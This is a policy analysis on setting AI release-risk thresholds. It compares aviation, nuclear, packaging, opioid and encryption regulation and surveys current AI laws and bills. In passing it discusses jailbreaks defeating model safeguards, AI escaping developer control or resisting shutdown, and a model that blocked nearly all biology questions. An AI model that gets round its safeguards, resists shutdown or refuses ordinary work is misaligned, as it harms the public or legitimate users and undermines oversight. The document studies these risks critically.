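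The rule also gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of benefit. A legislature could reasonably give harm more weight, since the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers while the harm may fall on people who never used the model. Similarly, under HSE's chemical guidance, a company had to adopt a safety measure unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance mentioned a suggested upper ratio of 10 to 1, which would lower the break-even probability in the cyberattack example from 0.2% to 0.02%.

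Experts disagree about whether cost-benefit analysis is ready for use. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical, uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should eventually be part of the decision, because otherwise nobody counts what is lost when a useful model is withheld. But those benefits are spread widely and hard to predict. Nobody can say how likely a particular model is to help cure cancer, for example, or how to compare that with deaths from terrorism. Caputo and colleagues recommend concentrating on harm until measurement improves.

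The caution is justified because the rule can support either decision. If credible estimates of the probability of an attack run from 0.01% to 1%, the expected damage in the example runs from $10 million to $1 billion, a range that includes the $200 million. The rule is still useful for finding the assumption that matters most. Here, the regulator would learn more from investigating the chance of an attack than from refining the $200 million figure.

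### What the experts recommend

The Oxford group wanted risk tiers to reflect expected harm instead of capability alone. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. Developers would estimate a model's tier before training and revise it during training, before release and whenever new tools or attackers changed the risk.

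The group preferred numerical estimates where the evidence allows them. It thought cyberattacks were a good place to start because defenders already record many incidents. It recommended detailed scenarios for dangers that are very hard to quantify, such as loss of control, and capability thresholds as a fallback for dangers that don't fit either method.

The group also recommended a safety buffer, so that measurement errors do not put a dangerous model in too low a tier. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate could be five times too low, the developer should have to show a risk below 1 in 50,000. The buffer should be larger for more severe tiers. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin but companies' policies often leave it out.

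Newer papers disagree about how far to trust numerical risk estimates. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that rigorous modelling, including estimates of likelihood and severity, should be the cornerstone of managing AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than it is, and that some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, are hard to express as a clear estimate. A regulator can accept both points by requiring a range and the assumptions behind it instead of a single figure.

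Another disagreement is over whether to judge a model by comparing it with existing ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would base a model's requirements on how it compares with the best models whose weights are unpublished. Releases that surpass those models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while releases well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This saves effort on models that add little beyond existing ones, but as the best models improve, a model that would have required an audit one year could qualify for light treatment the next with the same abilities. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model may cause, since later modifications can weaken its protections.

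The experts have also done little work on adding risks together. Companies usually judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find no settled method for combining the results. Suppose a law allows a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four dangers. A model at the limit for all four would have a combined risk of about 0.04% a year. Ten such models from different companies would have a combined risk of about 0.4% a year, or roughly 4% over a decade, if the risks are independent. A limit that looks strict for one danger in one model may therefore allow far more risk than the public would accept from the whole industry.

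This is a reason for governments to start with the total risk they will tolerate and divide it among developers, even though the division would be rough. Caputo and colleagues believe that governments should set the acceptable level after public deliberation, because companies face pressure to cut corners on the systems that pose the most risk. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, agrees that weighing risks against benefits requires public debate and cannot be a purely technical decision.

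## How do other fields regulate products that cannot be made perfectly safe?

Governments already regulate aircraft, reactors, medicines and other products that no manufacturer can make perfectly safe. Aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on accidents, which mostly begin with a broken part, a mistake or a natural event. Other laws deal with safeguards that people try to defeat, such as child-resistant bottle caps and pills made hard for drug users to crush. These cases are closer to AI, because a jailbreak is also an attempt to get past a safeguard.

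### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a US passenger aircraft before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer analyses what could go wrong, and the agency decides whether the analysis is good enough. The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to meet the rule, gives these limits:

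| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times across all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million |
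| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never, across all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from British officials' work on Concorde. They wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures of the aircraft's systems to be no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They found it impractical to check this total one hazard at a time, so they assumed there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number, which therefore rests partly on a convenient guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail.

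Manufacturers could not confirm the figure by flying their aircraft, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the reliability of the parts. If a crash requires two independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in that hour, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10 billion.

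The FAA does not fully trust this arithmetic. With very narrow exceptions, it does not allow a design in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The manufacturer must also look for common causes, such as a fire or a maintenance error, that could disable both systems at once. The FAA can still reject a design that meets the number if experience shows that the failure does happen. It also says that the figures are not targets for the accident rate and apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards.

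For some equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability estimate. Evacuations, for example, vary too much for anyone to calculate how likely a failed escape slide or emergency light is to cost lives. Legislators could take the same approach to AI dangers that nobody can quantify.

### When aircraft safeguards failed

The limits did not prevent every accident they were meant to. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that tightened the standards, attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to weak controls on latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup system can break and stay broken until the crew needs it. Under the old rules, the FAA could certify an aircraft in which one latent failure and one further failure would cause a catastrophe.

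The agency's guidance illustrates the change with a design in which the backup has a 4 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden failure, and the main system has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight. The chance of both is 1 in a billion. The design still fails under the new rule, because the chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000, however reliable the main system is.

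In 1999, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, made two of the recommendations behind the rule. The FAA did not issue the rule until 25 years later. European regulators had already adopted consistent criteria for hidden failures in 2020.

The FAA can act much faster against one aircraft type. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The aircraft stayed grounded until the agency approved a redesign in November 2020. Congress then told the FAA to get clearer documentation from manufacturers about how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

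### Nuclear power and the risk to neighbours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adopted safety goals in 1986 that limit how much risk a plant should add for people living nearby. As the NRC summarises them, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, for example, reactor accidents should kill no more than 5 in 10 million. The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have shaped many of the agency's decisions.

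Estimating how many neighbours a reactor accident would kill is hard, because the number depends on the weather and on how quickly people leave. Regulators therefore use two substitute measures that are easier to calculate. One is the chance that the reactor core is seriously damaged, with a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The other is the chance of a large release of radioactive material before neighbours can get away, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, found significant margins between these guidelines and the health goals, which suggests that a plant that only just met the guidelines would still be well within the goals.

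Meltdowns can still happen even if every reactor meets the core-damage guideline. If 100 reactors each had exactly the guideline's 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years.

People who cite nuclear power as a model for AI sometimes overstate how strictly it is regulated. The US guideline for reactor core damage is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the limit 100 times stricter, saying that US plants win approval only if a study puts the yearly meltdown risk below 1 in a million. In the UK, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above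 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The US guidelines do much of their work when an operator wants to change an existing plant, for example by testing a pump less often. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC sorts such requests by how much they would raise the yearly chance of core damage:

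| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the regulator responds |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

Limiting a plant's total risk as well as each increase deals with much of the problem of risk creep. Suppose a change adds 8 in a million to a plant's risk. The operator can apply for it if the plant's total is now 30 in a million, but not if it is 95 in a million, because the change would take the total past the guideline of 100 in a million. A marginal-risk test for AI could use the same two limits. It would be harder to apply, though, because AI developers all add to a shared total, while each reactor has its own.

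The regulator describes the lines between these categories as "intentionally blurry". Its staff keep some discretion and examine a request more closely as it nears a line. This is justified because the risk models omit some factors. According to the guide, nobody can yet calculate how the quality of a plant's management affects its risk. Operators therefore cannot rely on a favourable risk estimate alone. They must also show that several independent layers of protection remain.

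Accidents have changed nuclear rules too. The regulator set its safety goals in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, it ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of power.

US nuclear rules are becoming more flexible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a new optional licensing route, Part 53, that is less prescriptive than the older ones (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026)). Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets and show how the design meets them (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*). The NRC revised its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule (ANS, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). In July it proposed further changes to licensing, and also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation "as low as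 reasonably achievable" while keeping the exposure limits unchanged (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)).

An AI company would probably welcome the freedom to choose its own risk measure. A nuclear regulator can allow this because its staff have spent decades checking risk calculations and can tell when an applicant has left something out, but no AI regulator has that experience.

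### Bottle caps that children try to open

Child-resistant packaging is a clear example of a safeguard that the law allows to fail sometimes. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 defines it as packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly" (quoted in Consumer Product Safety Commission [CPSC], 1995). The definition explicitly does not require the packaging to keep out every child.

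*Poison Prevention Packaging* (eCFR, 1973), the current text of the federal rules, sets out the test for child-resistant packaging. Testers give pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months packages to open in a familiar place, such as their nursery school. After five minutes, an adult shows the children how the package opens, and they get five more minutes. The tester also tells children who have not used their teeth that they may. At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end.

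Testing begins with 50 children. If the result is unclear, the testers add groups of 50 until they reach 200.

| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass | Openings in first 5 minutes: fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass | Openings in full 10 minutes: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
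| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

The pass mark is stricter for a small panel because luck matters more. If 15% of all children could open a package within five minutes, the chance that three or fewer in a group of 50 would open it is only about 5%. A package that passes after 50 children is therefore very likely to be better than the legal minimum. By the same reasoning, a developer with little evidence should need a better result in tests of its AI safeguards.

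Packaging that seals pills in individual pockets fails the child-resistance test if a child gets at more than eight pills, or at enough to cause serious injury or illness in a 25-pound child, whichever is fewer. An AI regulator could similarly count a jailbreak as a failure only when it gives the user enough help to cause serious harm.

The law also limits the burden on adults. At least 90% of a panel of older adults must be able to use the package. Before 1995 the panel consisted of younger adults, and the CPSC changed it to make closures easier for older people to open. Easier closures also protect children, since someone who struggles with a cap may leave it off. Manufacturers may sell one size in an ordinary package for elderly or disabled customers, as long as they also offer a child-resistant version and label the ordinary one "This Package for Households Without Young Children". This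 exemption resembles the arrangement for Mythos 5, except that Anthropic checks its customers, while anyone can buy the ordinary package off a pharmacy shelf.

The Commission decides which substances need child-resistant packaging and sets the standard, but it may not prescribe a design, so manufacturers can use any closure that passes. They must send the Commission samples, but they don't need approval for each closure before selling it. The Commission can seek a recall of packages that don't meet the standard. A package that meets it remains legal even if a child opens it, because the law does not require packaging that no child can open.

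A four-year-old who works out how to open a child-resistant cap can show a brother or sister, but someone who posts a jailbreak online makes it available to every attacker at once. The share of testers who succeed is therefore a poor measure for AI unless the test also accounts for how easily others could copy the first success.

### Painkillers that users crush

Drug users adapt to safeguards more than small children do. Some people crush long-acting opioid pills to snort or inject the whole dose at once, so manufacturers have developed pills that are hard to crush or turn to gel in water. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company describe such a pill as abuse-deterrent if studies show that it meaningfully discourages abuse. The agency states in its guidance that the term does not mean abuse-proof.

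The FDA expects several kinds of evidence. Laboratory staff try to crush and dissolve the pill, other researchers measure how quickly the drug reaches the blood, and experienced recreational users rate how much they like the altered product. After the pill goes on sale, the company studies whether abuse has fallen. The laboratory tests resemble a search for jailbreaks, and the studies after sale resemble monitoring for misuse, which AI developers already do.

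Opana ER, a strong opioid made by Endo, shows how such a safeguard can backfire. Endo reformulated the pill in 2012 to make it harder to crush and snort. Some users began injecting it instead, and investigators linked this to an HIV outbreak in Indiana and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In June 2017 the FDA concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and asked Endo to stop selling it, saying it would move to withdraw approval if the company refused. Endo agreed the next month.

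The new coating may have deterred snorting, but the FDA judged the product by the full effects of its release, including what users did when their usual method stopped working. A regulator that measured only how often an AI classifier blocks dangerous requests would miss attackers who switched to a less protected model.

### Guns that owners can convert

US machine gun law depends partly on how easily someone could undo a safeguard. The National Firearms Act covers any weapon that fires automatically or "can be readily restored" to do so, so a manufacturer or owner can't avoid the law by disabling automatic fire in a way that is simple to reverse. The Act also covers parts designed solely to convert a gun into a machine gun, much as an AI law might cover software built to remove a model's safeguards.

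Congress did not define "readily", so courts have had to decide what it means. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a gun could be "readily" restored even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. Judges in such cases consider the time, skill and tools the work requires. AI testers report similar information when they say that a jailbreak took an expert seven hours.

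The word "readily" makes gun law flexible but less certain. A gun owner may not know whether a particular gun can be "readily" repaired until a court decides, and by then the owner may face prison. A "reasonably robust" standard for AI safeguards would be similarly uncertain unless the regulator published examples or the number of hours safeguards must withstand attack. The government can prosecute the person who has an illegal gun, but a rule for AI models would mostly fall on the developer, who may not know who broke the safeguards.

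### Encryption and the outdated number

In the 1990s the United States used a precise technical limit to regulate exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use encryption to hide from American intelligence agencies, so they generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

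Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, so a computer that tries a billion a second would need about 18 minutes to try them all. A 56-bit key would take the same computer up to 2.3 years, and a 128-bit key far longer than the age of the universe. Each time computers double in speed, a key of fixed length loses one bit of protection.

The limit on key length for exported encryption soon became a problem. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary university computers. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit keys under certain conditions, but in 1998 a digital-rights group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke one in 56 hours. American companies complained that the limit forced them to sell weak products abroad while foreign competitors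 sold strong ones. In January 2000 the government dropped the length limit for most commercial products and relied mainly on a technical review before export.

Officials had chosen a number that anyone could check, and for a few years it roughly separated what intelligence agencies could break from what they couldn't. The limit failed because computers improved and banks and shops came to need strong encryption to do business online. A threshold in training compute has the same appeal and could go out of date in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's proposal would prohibit any model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP until countries agreed to lift the cap. A fixed threshold is less risky if the law requires a review by a set date.

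### Are AI models like cars, aircraft or drugs?

The best-known comparison of this kind is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposals in June 2026. He wrote that the best analogy for AI at its current stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He would model AI regulation on the FAA.

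His three examples have very different rules. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government relies mainly on recalls to fix defects. Aircraft manufacturers must get their designs approved first, and drug companies need approval based on clinical trials. A legislator who accepts the analogy must still choose among these systems.

Amodei's own essay gives a reason to choose carefully. He complains that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and fears that AI will produce more new medicines than regulators can handle. An AI regulator working at that pace would still be examining models long after their developers had replaced them. By comparison, Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks of the June dispute.

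The comparison with aircraft is strong in some respects. Aircraft makers and AI developers know far more about their products than their customers do, so both need outside scrutiny. Both also rely on layers of protection that can fail together. The FAA would require evidence that two safeguards are independent, and the overlapping failures of OpenAI's checks on GPT-5.6 show why an AI regulator should too. Hidden failures also matter in both fields. In Anthropic's cyber tests, for example, a configuration mistake went unnoticed. AI developers could adopt the FAA's practice of regularly checking that each safeguard still works.

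The comparison with aviation is weaker on failure data. Aircraft engineers can calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure because they have records of how often pumps, valves and sensors break. The FAA keeps the old figures because decades of flying have shown that the method works. AI developers have only a few years of experience with fast-changing products, and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A legal limit of one in a billion would therefore look rigorous, but a regulator would have no way to check whether a model met it.

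Aircraft also have **stable designs**. The FAA approves a type of aircraft expecting the manufacturer to build every copy to the same design and airlines to operate and maintain it as approved. By contrast, an AI developer may change its classifiers, tools and access rules many times after release, and customers connect the model to software that the developer has never seen. Nuclear regulation offers a partial solution, since it sorts changes by how much risk they add. An AI regulator could let developers make low-risk changes freely and require new tests for riskier ones, such as opening a restricted model to the public.

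**Adaptive adversaries** are a more serious problem for the analogy. Unlike metal fatigue, people trying to jailbreak a model look for its weakest point and learn from earlier attempts, so the chance that a safeguard fails depends on who is attacking and what they have learned. Aviation also faces hijackers, but it relies on passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors to stop them, and the FAA does not expect manufacturers to prove that hijackings are one-in-a-billion events. Opioid regulation is a better guide here than aircraft regulation because the FDA monitors how people respond to a safeguard after the product is on sale.

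The last difficulty is **harm to third parties**. Most of the people an aircraft puts at risk have chosen to board it, and a patient can discuss a drug's side effects with a doctor before taking it. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have used the model that helped cause it. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, since its safety goals protect neighbours who have little choice about the plant. Some regulators are stricter where third parties are especially vulnerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that US oil and gas facilities face tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. But these limits depend on knowing where the victims would be, and a misused model could harm people anywhere. The worst case is also larger than a plane crash, because a pandemic can keep spreading.

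Amodei accepts that his comparison may not last, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules than he now proposes. That would be a different kind of regulation, since governments control such materials by deciding who may have them. The Future of Life Institute would already go further for systems that match human experts across many tasks and act on their own. It would require a mathematical proof that the developer can control them, including that they will never resist being turned off. Neither the FAA nor the NRC requires such a proof for a whole aircraft or reactor.

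AI is easier to regulate than any of the physical products in one respect, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A carmaker has to find its customers and persuade them to bring their cars in, which can take years. An AI regulator can therefore accept somewhat more uncertainty before release, provided it learns about problems quickly and the harm is not already done.

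### What carries over to AI

The numerical limits for aircraft and reactors suit AI poorly, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough. The structure of the packaging rule suits it much better. The rule allows an imperfect safeguard, but it specifies who will try to defeat it, how often it must hold, how much it may inconvenience everyone else and what happens to a product that falls short. An AI law could make the same choices. The numbers in the last column are invented.

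| Choice | Child-resistant packaging | Possible rule for a model with dangerous cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks the safeguard | 50 to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months | 40 security specialists with 50 hours each and every published jailbreak |
| What counts as failure | Opening the package, or reaching a harmful number of pills | Getting help with a full attack that existing tools could not provide |
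| Pass rate | 85% of children fail before a demonstration, 80% after it | At least 38 of the 40 specialists fail, and nobody succeeds within 20 hours |
| Cost to legitimate users | At least 90% of older adults can use the package | The model answers at least 95% of ordinary questions from hospital security teams |
| Exemption | One ordinary package size with a warning label | A less restricted version for organisations the developer has checked |
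| Route to withdrawal | Recall of packages that do not meet the standard | Suspension if a new jailbreak takes the model below the pass mark, until a fix passes the same test |

The pass rate for AI has a second part, a minimum time before the first successful jailbreak, because that jailbreak may be the only one an attacker needs to copy. In a packaging test, it matters little whether the first child opens the bottle after one minute or four. Letting one child in five open it is tolerable partly because each opening endangers only one household. As in any other release test, the mark for AI should depend on expected harm, so it should be stricter for a model that could help start a pandemic than for one that could help with fraud.

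The limit on inconvenience would be new for AI. A regulator that looked only at attacks would push developers to block harmless requests more often. The launch version of Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology questions, so it might have passed a test that looked only at attacks, but it would have failed one that also limited inconvenience.

The encryption limit suggests that a pass should expire, because attackers' tools improve every few months, whereas children's hands are no stronger than they were in 1973. A developer might have to repeat the test every six months, with jailbreaks discovered since the last test.

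A rule like this would have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5. Officials could still have suspended the model for a few days while they checked Amazon's report. To keep it off the market longer, they would have had to show that the technique lowered the safeguards below the published mark, and Anthropic would have known which test it had to pass to bring the model back.

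## What tests do current laws and bills apply?

No AI law yet contains a test as specific as the one for child-resistant packaging. US state laws mostly require developers to explain how they manage risk. The newer federal bills would let an agency or a court stop a model's release, as would one of the two proposals from leading developers.

| Instrument | Coverage threshold | Release test | Who decides | Remedy |
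|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risks must be acceptable under the developer's own criteria | Developer, supervised by the European Commission | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California S.B. 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | None | Developer | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
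| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | None | Developer | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois S.B. 315 (from 2027) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties for large companies | None, but yearly audits | Developer | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Most capable models | None; voluntary review | Developer | None |
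| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with two higher tiers | No "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Suspension or restriction, fines |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Government may block dangerous models | Commerce Department | Blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Commerce Department | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government safety standards | Commerce Department | Blocked release, civil penalties, liability |
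| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Most advanced models | Not judged unsafe | Government; company may go to court | Blocked release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models, no fixed line | None; mandatory evaluation | Developer | Liability for severe harm |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP plus a size test | No "significant risk" of catastrophe after safeguards | Agency or court, relying on evaluators | Fines, deployment bans, restrictions |
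| Anthropic's October draft bill | Frontier models | No risk of a catastrophe above fixed sizes | Federal judge | Court order |

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most later American laws and bills follow California's definition of catastrophic risk. California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

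The two figures set how large the harm must be, but how likely it must be depends on the words "foreseeable and material". The harm must also come from a "single incident". If a model helped criminals steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the $2 billion in losses would not meet the definition unless a court treated the thefts as one incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that a federal draft from June 2026 left out the single-incident condition. The bill that grew out of the draft in July restored it.

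### Europe lets developers set the limit

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a release test now in force, although companies write much of the test themselves. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can add a capable model that falls below the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

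The Act does not specify how much risk may remain. Companies can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. The criteria must be measurable, be based at least partly on what the model can do, and include a safety margin. For example, a company that considers a score of 60% on a virology test unacceptable might act at 50%. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

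This is a real release test, because a company that finds a risk unacceptable has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. But two companies can choose different limits for the same danger. The main check on them is the Commission, which can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

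The Code requires less work from companies whose models are "similarly safe or safer". A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model scores no higher than a suitable reference model on relevant benchmarks, creates no new kinds of risk and has no known differences that would make it more dangerous. A more capable model doesn't qualify, which limits the gradual rise in accepted risk that many marginal-risk tests allow. However, the exemption relies on benchmarks that may not measure the ability that matters.

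### What the state laws require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

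The laws differ mostly in their details. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to FPF, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, though one release could involve several violations. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

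None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing an unsafe model. California's comes closest, because it makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but this also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises never to release a model that helps novices make a nerve agent breaks the law if it releases one, while a company that promises only to "carefully consider" that risk may not be breaking the law if it does the same.

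Illinois adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could expose a company that ignores its own framework, and the publicity might deter others. But the law does not let auditors block a release. It also has no licensing system for auditors, unlike the federal draft that FPF compared it with.

### The release ban that two states dropped

Legislators in both California and New York originally passed stronger bills. According to the California Assembly's analysis of S.B. 53, the 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, targeted models that posed "an unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

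In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A better coverage threshold could have met this second objection, but the first was more fundamental because it questioned whether anyone knew enough about AI to write such rules.

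New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The act prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with language close to California's. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul presented the new version as a common standard for the country's leading technology states.

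Courts regularly apply the idea of "unreasonable risk" in negligence cases, comparing the likelihood and size of a harm with the burden of preventing it, so the term is less vague than it sounds. But they usually do so after an accident. RAISE would have required developers to make that judgement before a release, in a field with few precedents, with a possible fine if a court later disagreed. The amended law is easier to obey because it leaves the decision to the developer.

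### Federal review without a statute

The June 2 executive order made federal review voluntary, but the government has since gained more influence over releases. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) called the administration's later framework a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October, officials had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

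The Trump administration has also asked companies for promises through the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a "morally binding" agreement that relies largely on companies policing themselves (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

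An unpublished framework can change quickly and keep classified information secret. But a developer can't tell in advance what it has to do, and the public can't check whether two companies got the same treatment.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sorts developers into three tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, taking it from a longer draft they had written. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Mythos's cyber capabilities helped persuade Trahan to support the draft.

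| Tier | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a licensed organisation continuously assess its safety |

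Officials could raise these thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. Officials would have to take better algorithms into account, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below the compute threshold.

The licensed organisation would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. It would fail if its expected benefits were $3 billion a year and pass if they were $8 billion, although the danger to the public is the same. The test could therefore allow a more dangerous model if it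 is also more useful.

Failing this test would not by itself block a release. The organisation would recommend fixes, and the developer would have to report what it planned to do about them. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

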